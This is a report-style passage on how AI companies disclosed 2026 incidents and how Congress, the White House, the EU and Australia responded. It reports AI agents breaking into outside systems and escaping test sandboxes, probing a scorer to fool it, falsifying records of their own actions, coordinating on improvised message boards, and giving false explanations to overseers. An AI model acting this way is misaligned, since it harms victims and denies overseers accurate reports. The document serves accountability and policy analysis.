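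The effect of Anthropic's warning is hard to separate from the effect of the ability it described. Security agencies worked with Anthropic on the release of Mythos and had their own means of learning what it could do. If the company had released the model quietly, the agencies might have discovered its abilities later, perhaps after an attack, and acted more harshly. Anthropic's openness therefore probably made the government take an interest in Mythos sooner, and without that openness the order against Fable would have been less likely that week.

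Stan goes further and writes that no AI company has had its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". The evidence for this is mostly the order of events and Sacks's post. But Anthropic's candour did hurt it in June. It had spent two months describing Mythos as a danger to the world's software, and then had to persuade officials in one afternoon that a way into the same model was nothing to worry about, which might have been easier for a developer that had said less.

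## How soon and how fully do AI companies report what goes wrong?

In July 2026, weeks after getting its models back online, Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. By the end of September, OpenAI, Meta and Google had also acknowledged that their AI systems had intruded on other people's computers. The dates in these cases show how long the companies took to discover a problem and how long they then waited to tell anyone.

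### When each party found out

The table lists the main incidents. All dates are in 2026 unless it gives another year, and a dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victim | When an authority heard | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face |
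| Claude models break into three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one it could not reach | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into other systems | January | August | By September | – | September | Anthropic |
| Meta model hacks a company during a safety test | – | – | – | – | August | Meta |
| Breaches by Google's AI | May | – | – | – | September | The press |
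| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | 10 September | – | OpenAI, to the government |
| Claude sends police a false homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police |
| Claude files 20 US visa applications | May to August, or from August 2025 | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | The press |

Sources disagree about when the visa applications were filed. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts one in May and 19 in August. But PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a State Department official dated the 19 to August 2025. If that is right, some of the forms went unnoticed for more than a year. The department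 processed none of the applications because they were incomplete.

Splitting each delay in two makes the cases easier to compare.

| Incident | From the event to the company's discovery | From discovery to telling the victim | From the event to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 5 days (10 for OpenAI's part) |
| Three organizations | 3–4 months for the earliest | 3 days | 3–4 months for the earliest |
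| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 months | – | About 8 months |
| Google's breaches | – | – | About 4 months |
| Medicare portal | About 2 months | 10–40 days | – |
| False homicide tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |
| Visa applications | 1–4 months, or up to 13 | 1–2 weeks | 2–5 months, or up to 14 |

In most of these cases, the company took far longer to discover the incident than to decide whom to tell. The public announcement came 83 days after the false tip, and Anthropic didn't notice the tip for the first 72. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would therefore have shortened most of these delays only a little.

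Philadelphia's police called Anthropic's delay in reporting its AI model's false homicide tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. They complained about slow detection as well as slow reporting. A spam filter had stopped the tip before any investigator read it. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police, compared with three days for the much more serious break-ins in July. It may have given minor incidents less priority or wanted to finish reviewing a larger batch.

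Outsiders were the first to disclose four of the eight cases, but this overstates how much they discovered for themselves. The police had learned of the tip from Anthropic two days before they announced it, and the State Department had also heard from the company by the time the visa story was public. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion into its systems itself, though it did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

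Researchers outside the companies sometimes find incidents too. The research lab Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that it tentatively linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

Some employees may see a problem weeks before anyone in charge of the company understands it. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face about its models' involvement on 20 July, the day it discovered the connection. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* makes it sound as though OpenAI withheld the news. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

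But the same account describes several warnings that came before the attack:

- Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took it offline and restricted what agents could do.
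- On 7 July, the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents got out again the next day and attacked Hugging Face on the 11th.

If OpenAI "knew" on 26 May, it had more than six weeks to prevent the attack. OpenAI replies that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time what the agents' communication meant, but it concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put these signals in its headline, but the public knows about them only because OpenAI included them in its report.

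This makes it hard for a regulator to use the date a company learned of a problem. That date might be when an employee sent a worried message, or only when a manager reached a formal conclusion. A company that counts only the formal conclusion can appear to report promptly even if an employee raised the problem much earlier.

### Quick reports and full reports

OpenAI took five weeks to follow its short statement about the Hugging Face hack with a detailed report. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part in the hack and promised a technical report. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI had given no date for providing it. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's long account with OpenAI's list. OpenAI presented at a security conference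 on 5 August and published its 37-page report on 26 August.

The later disclosures were much worse for OpenAI than the basic story. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Agents had already used other people's login details on Hugging Face in May. OpenAI disclosed those earlier events although it found no evidence linking them to the July attack and Hugging Face's announcement had not covered them.

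Anthropic published sooner and then had to correct itself. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared six days after the company found the break-ins and blamed them mainly on an operational failure. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company therefore thought the models had mistaken the real systems they attacked for part of the exercise.

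Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation after a longer study. It found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish their task. When researchers replayed part of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed, and that it had limited its first analysis because it wanted to disclose quickly.

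The July version also made the model look better, since a misconfigured test reflects less poorly on a model than recklessness does. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who read only the first report was misinformed about the cause. Regulators could address this by asking for basic facts within days and an explanation later.

The July review had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found the January incident in August, while gathering material for outside investigators. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four it knew about. The search did find the minor incidents that Anthropic reported in October, according to the company's statement in PJ Media.

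The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an Anthropic risk report that corrected an earlier one. The risk report also disclosed that a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic found the gap only after an outside tip, and closed it within hours of confirming it.

### What outside reviewers added

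OpenAI brought in two outside research groups: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI wrote in its own report that the agents were trying to steal solutions to their test. In its 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

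The difference affects the remedy. A company could stop agents from stealing answers by keeping the answers off the internet, but agents might still break out to deceive whatever is judging them.

METR also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognized that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. Some had also found ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Companies reconstruct incidents from such records, so this finding casts some doubt on other incident reports too.

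The review was narrow, as METR acknowledges. OpenAI chose the period reviewed, 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript came from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the events in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Fortune (2026) also noted the restricted dates. No outsider has therefore checked what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack or how they responded, which is the part of the story most damaging to the company.

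OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except the general terms of the review. METR said that, apart from removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In a footnote, METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgments during editing, but it stood by its findings. METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

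Even so, the researchers got more access than a company would have to give a journalist. They had planned to stay for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. Their main practical problem was getting through more than a thousand very long transcripts. They relied on AI agents to read much of the material, though they said the agents were often unreliable.

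METR's agreement with Anthropic looks broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

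### How companies score more generally

There are too few incidents to show whether companies are becoming more open. Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure openness more broadly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100. Developers get a point for each item of information they disclose, such as the source of their training data, the computing power they used, the risks they tested for and how people use the model.

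| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers' own search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies, including facts not published before |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | Company reports, or the researchers' search where a company sent none |

The fall in 2025 happened partly because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies that had published little, including xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, so the new companies do not explain all of the decline. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. The large frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

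A company can get a high score even if it reports accidents slowly. Many of the points concern data, computing power and business practices, and a developer could earn most of them without ever describing a failure.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises of 2023. The average company scored just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

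The study could count only what companies had made public. Its low score for model weights may therefore mean that some companies protected their weights badly, while others protected them well but said little because a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. MIT Technology Review did its own check a year after the companies made their promises. It found progress on testing and on marking AI-generated content, but little on transparency or accountability.

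System cards are easier to check for lateness, because the model and its card each have a release date. Several cards in 2025 came late or never appeared.

| Model | First release in 2025 | System card or equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – |
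| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a card. Under either argument, the company decides when its promise applies. The public could already use the models, so a card that arrived three weeks later could not help the first users decide whether to start.

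### What keeps facts inside

Many employees who know about a problem have promised not to discuss it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used similar clauses in some cases and said it would not enforce them.

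In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise such concerns with regulators and the public, and to create an anonymous way to do so. They accepted that companies should still be able to protect trade secrets.

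Involving lawyers can also keep more of an incident secret. OpenAI says that outside counsel supported its response to the Hugging Face attack, and that experts such as the security firm CrowdStrike assisted counsel. In the United States, this arrangement can shield some of an investigation from people who later sue the company. It is ordinary practice after a breach, and it didn't stop OpenAI from publishing a long report. But lawyers usually see a risk in disclosing more about what employees knew.

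Companies sometimes delay or withhold information to protect others. When OpenAI's staff found a flaw in another company's software on 5 July, OpenAI told that company the next day and the public much later. Security researchers normally do this, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Anthropic likewise withheld most of its July transcripts to protect the organizations that Claude had attacked, and some of those involved in the October cases asked it not to name them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

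A sound security reason for withholding information usually covers only particular details and lasts only until the flaw is fixed. It rarely justifies hiding an incident from its victim or the authorities. In METR's review, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, citing intellectual property, a commercial concern.

Companies have also decided on their own to keep whole incidents secret. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the police, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and had no link to a foreign government, according to the New York Times. The public learned of the breach about 15 months after employees did, when the newspaper reported it in July 2024.

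Fear of the government can have the same effect. Anthropic told investors in the autumn of 2026 that its public statements on AI regulation might lead to investigations, licensing restrictions or visa measures against its staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Companies list many risks in such filings, so the warning does not show that officials had taken visa action. But after the events of June, the company had some reason to think that speaking candidly could hurt it.

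### What employees said in November

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their strongest models. The report drew on more than two dozen people. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), some thought the problem could be solved, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and a third group considered keeping the models for internal use.

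The employees worried that stronger models were getting better at cheating to earn the rewards developers give for passing tests in training, even when that meant getting around safeguards. They also worried that the newest models showed less of the written reasoning researchers had been reading to check them, and sometimes gave false explanations to satisfy the people watching. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that in some tests staff had found the systems difficult or at times impossible to control.

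The companies confirmed only part of this. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe and that it was willing to hold back at its own expense. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had delayed releases and training. The delays are consistent with the employees' account but don't establish how badly the models behaved.

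Neither company stopped releasing models altogether. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two new models a week before the article was published. Those models were different from the unreleased systems that worried staff, but the public could not compare the two groups.

The employees who described what particular models had done asked for anonymity, though people at these companies could evidently state opinions about policy in public. In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put their names to a letter asking the US government to support ways of controlling the pace of development. Without names, model versions or test results, outsiders can't check the anonymous employees' claims or tell how many colleagues disagreed.

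The companies themselves announced most of the break-ins at other organizations, though often late, while employees' doubts about models still inside the laboratories became public through a news site. The enforcement model predicts this difference, but OpenAI's account of the break-in to its own office systems is an exception.

### Why an open company can look worse

Every table of incidents contains only those that someone discovered and made public. The number on record depends on three things:

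published incidents = actual incidents × share discovered × share disclosed

Suppose one company has 10 incidents, discovers 8 of them and discloses all 8. Another has 40 incidents, discovers 4 and discloses 2. Judging by disclosures alone, the second company looks safer, even though it had four times as many incidents.

The 2026 cases show how much disclosure depends on companies looking for incidents. Anthropic found the intrusions that month only because it began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The two victims it could reach had not noticed them. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the public might never have heard of the intrusions, so fear of discovery is a weaker explanation for this disclosure than for OpenAI's. But employees, journalists and officials would all have been asking at the time whether Claude had done the same thing.

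Searching for incidents also takes substantial resources. Anthropic's wider search used software to pick out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, then had Claude examine those. The Next Web's "Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models" argues that the common factor in Anthropic's incidents was weak control over test environments, all of which came from one outside partner. Other developers may use similar environments without having searched their records as thoroughly.

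The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed after the July announcements that two disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry. The later admissions from Meta and Google make a wider problem more likely, but they don't show which company has the most incidents. A developer missing from the table may have had no incidents, may not have looked for them, or may have found some and not disclosed them.

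Companies could make their records easier to compare by publishing how many runs they searched. Anthropic reported in July that 6 of the 141,006 test runs it searched led to a break-in, or about 4 in 100,000. That figure was incomplete because the search had missed the runs that included the January incident. OpenAI wrote that it had reviewed millions of runs for bad behaviour, but a comparison would also require the number of incidents it found and a shared definition of an incident.

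## How did governments respond to the incident reports of 2026?

On 31 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, two members of Congress asked Sam Altman for a briefing. By early December, senators, a new White House task force, the European Commission and Australia's parliament had also questioned AI companies about their incidents. Much of the information they sought had been left out of the companies' own reports.

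### Letters from Congress

Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, requested the briefing. In their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted online, they took most of their account of the attack from OpenAI's statement. They complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened, and for this they also cited a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. Hugging Face had not known who attacked it, so the subcommittee would not have known to ask OpenAI without the company's admission.

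Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a group of House members who sent OpenAI a longer list of questions on 10 August. OpenAI's reply three weeks later mostly pointed to material that was already public. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and complained that the company had not released the agents' logs. He listed questions that OpenAI had left unanswered, including:

- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission;
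- whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as some reports claimed;
- whether the company had told law enforcement or any government agency about the attack;
- what had happened to the passwords and data that the agents took.

OpenAI had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its reply, without describing them or saying how many there were. Casar quoted the footnote to the company as a sign that it knew of more incidents than it had described.

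The next inquiry came from Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. His letter to Altman dates from 8 September according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, and from 9 September according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents.

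Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hawley said he was responding to the findings of OpenAI's internal investigation, which the company had published two weeks earlier. He called it "reckless" to continue the tests after staff had seen agents misbehave. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that the evidence for this charge came from OpenAI's own timeline. Hawley also objected that the company had "redacted many important details". An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

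Hawley was responding to warnings from Anthropic researchers as well as to the report. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from the company with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put the chance of that within a decade above 10%, a figure Hawley used in his letter. At a hearing on 30 September, however, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The warnings probably made the inquiry more urgent, but he did not need them to argue that companies should pay for the damage their agents cause.

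Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, relied more on outside researchers, who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that the company had known about the site by June. Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents were using other sites, and why it had not disclosed this. He also used one of OpenAI's own safety disclosures to challenge the company. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it acknowledged that the model was "less monitorable". Six days later, Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released it anyway.

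OpenAI could legally leave questions in these letters unanswered because none of the letters was a subpoena. At Hawley's hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, urged the government and companies to tell the public more about incidents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. By then, Hawley had outlined a bill that would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly.

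Casar and Blumenthal had even less leverage, because their party controlled neither chamber. Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Committees could then demand the logs that OpenAI did not give Casar.

### A White House demand without a law behind it

President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after leading AI companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

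The Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle the technology. MeriTalk counts the 120 days from the Force's creation, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts them from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter. So the deadline is either 1 or 12 February 2027.

The summer's incidents were part of the background to the Force's creation, but it is harder to show that they caused it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that the announcement followed Trump's meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies. Clayton later described the Force's work as building on their accord. Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications can't have been a cause, because the company didn't tell the State Department about them until four days after the announcement.

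That disclosure prompted the Force's best-known demand. In a statement around 9 October, its leaders said that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was "not optional" and a critical national security duty, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. They warned every company that they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs. Clayton demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic, which told the Force that the activity had stopped.

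The statement has little legal force of its own. A White House task force can't impose a new duty on private companies without a basis in a statute, or in a rule or order issued under one. Neither RMF24 nor UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions any such law, and both note that the task force named no penalties. UA.News adds that the task force did not explain how it would check compliance. A company would not break the law just by ignoring the statement, although another law might require it to report the same incident.

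In a television interview on 17 October, Clayton argued that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk reports that he cited Anthropic's visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. This suggests that the statement had not already made reporting compulsory.

Companies still had reason to take the demand seriously. In June the government had used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline within hours, and officials might use another existing law against a company that defied them. A vague threat may persuade companies to report, but they still have to guess which incidents count and how quickly they must act.

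The Force began to organize reporting at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's leaders, took charge of building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including the control of models. Stan cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules.

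Its later steps have concerned coordination and the companies' own controls. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force that will organize its AI cases and act as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the founding memorandum as described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force when they want to open an AI investigation.

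On 3 December members of the Force met companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA lists no time limit for reporting an incident.

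### European requests and the testing question

On 31 July, two days before the European Commission gained the power to compel companies to provide information, its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents. Both companies had already briefed the Commission, according to The Financial Express.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, and the Commission announced them on 1 September. In one set, it asked selected developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's analysis, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. OpenAI published its detailed account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. If the safety requests went out before then, that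 account can't have prompted them, though the July statements and briefings could have.

The Office titled its August requests "Simple request for information", but Lawfare reports that developers of general-purpose models face fines if they fail to respond or give incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require these developers to produce documents and other information. The Act also provides for simple requests about certain AI systems that a company may leave unanswered, as Mondaq explains. If the Office goes on to evaluate a model itself, it can bring in outside experts and ask for the source code.

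Requests specifically to OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 9 October. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a story from the German news agency dpa-AFX, reported that the Commission had demanded information after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Punto Informatico attributes the requests to advice from the Commission's scientific experts. But the experts met on the day the story appeared, so the Office had probably prepared the requests before they met.

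Henna Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so she may have been describing both rounds. Bot Mutiny quotes no criticism by her of the documents the companies had volunteered. Euronews explained that the Office found them insufficient, but did not attribute that explanation to her.

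*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a fuller account that a Commission spokesperson gave later, as reported by the news site Rapporteur. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The first question was close to Casar's, and the last resembled Blumenthal's question about Astra. American and EU officials had both noticed that the companies described particular incidents in detail without giving a reliable total.

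OpenAI and Anthropic might argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, since many of the incidents happened during tests and some lawyers think the law covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Office would not apply the rules to testing itself. The Act would apply, however, if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first court disputes between the Commission and the companies.

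### The Australian hearing

Australia's case centred on OpenAI's response after it discovered that one of its agents had got into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. At a parliamentary hearing on the breach, the company admitted that this response was "not good enough".

OpenAI faced the hearing even though it had reported the breach itself. The admission concerned how the company had handled the breach. It had taken at least ten days to warn a health agency, which was hard to defend. Unlike the AI Office, members of parliament can't fine a company at a hearing, but they can get an executive to admit a failure in public.

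### What officials objected to

The table compares the complaints that officials made in Washington and Brussels.

| Authority | What it relied on | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Ogles and Ramirez, July | OpenAI's statement and press reports | OpenAI did not contain its agents or notice the attack in time |
| Casar, September | OpenAI's reply and published reports | The company withheld logs and left questions unanswered |
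| Hawley, September | OpenAI's August report and researchers' warnings | OpenAI continued testing after early signs of trouble and redacted details |
| Blumenthal, September | OpenAI's disclosures, METR's review, outside researchers and the press | OpenAI had not disclosed other incidents and limited METR's access |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Anthropic's notice to the State Department | Companies must report and repair harm without delay |
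| AI Office, October | The companies' voluntary documents, according to Euronews | The documents did not contain enough information |

The attack on Hugging Face prompted the first reaction, and complaints about missing information became more common as OpenAI published more. Officials could not ask about the warning signs from May until OpenAI had revealed them. A detailed report also let them compare its account with other evidence and see what it did not cover. Casar, for instance, objected to the short period that METR could examine, a limit METR had itself disclosed.

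Delays in disclosure mattered most when the victim was a public body. Philadelphia's police complained about a delay, and the Super Intelligence Force warned against delays after Claude had used a State Department website. These agencies were victims as well as authorities, which may explain why they cared more than the senators did about being told quickly.

### Did companies that came forward fare better?

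Anthropic's break-ins in July are the best comparison to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found and announced them itself, whereas OpenAI acknowledged its attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. Ogles, Ramirez, Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal all addressed their letters to OpenAI.

Members of Congress concentrated on OpenAI, perhaps because Anthropic had reported its own incidents or because OpenAI's attack was much larger. The AI Office and the FTC, which have stronger powers, sent demands to both companies.

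Anthropic's experience in October was less encouraging. It told the State Department about the visa applications fairly quickly after finding them, and the applications had not harmed the department's systems, yet the White House issued a public demand to Anthropic. OpenAI had disclosed in late September that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The White House does not seem to have issued a comparable statement then, and days later OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed the accord there with Trump, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

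This doesn't prove that officials favoured OpenAI. The Super Intelligence Force did not exist when OpenAI made its disclosure, and the force's later warning applied to every AI company. California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI that week. But Anthropic got no obvious credit for reporting a fairly minor incident that the department had apparently not noticed.

Google's case counts against the view that openness benefits companies. The press, not Google, revealed the company's breaches, yet Google is not among the publicly known recipients of the October requests.

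Private cooperation might help a company more than publicity does. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission did not send the August requests to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Talking to the regulator early is therefore a small advantage, but a limited one, since OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission in July and still received requests in October.

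None of these authorities appears to have promised companies lighter treatment for reporting incidents promptly, a promise the EPA makes to polluters. An AI company deciding whether to disclose an incident therefore had to guess how officials would react. In 2026 it could reasonably expect more questions if it published a full account, and accusations of concealment if it left something out.

### Few new rules despite more incidents

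President Trump repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation while the companies were disclosing repeated incidents. CBS News reported that he also opposed slowing development, and the accord he signed with the companies in September was voluntary. The summer and autumn of 2026 produced inquiries, demands and a task force that was still considering whether to recommend a duty to report, but no federal rules, which suggests that incident reports do not reliably lead to rules.

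The government also became less able to check what the companies reported. The Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, which had examined Anthropic's safeguards in June, has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, which could give the centre more influence or make its findings easier to suppress.

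Officials sometimes respond to a disclosure by playing down the danger. Three days after Anthropic announced its attack on new encryption standards, the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. That assessment may well be correct, but the public has to rely on the word of both the government and the company.

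## Can a company's own safety statements be used against it in law?

Most of the officials who questioned AI companies in 2026 had no AI law to enforce, so several turned to older laws. Consumer protection, securities and injury law apply to all companies, and a company's own statements can be evidence under each of them. US courts often exclude second-hand statements, but that rule does not cover a company's own statements when they are used against it. Opposing lawyers can generally show a jury the company's system cards, incident reports and blog posts if they are relevant to the case.

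### When a promise of safety is deceptive

The law that created the FTC bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and each half of the ban has its own test. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a company deceives consumers if:

- it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead them;
- the consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

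The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. Suppose a developer advertises that its agents cannot leave the workspace a customer gives them, but its logs show agents leaving. Business customers would reasonably rely on that claim when deciding whether to install the product, so the advertisement would probably meet all three conditions even if the marketing staff had never seen the logs.

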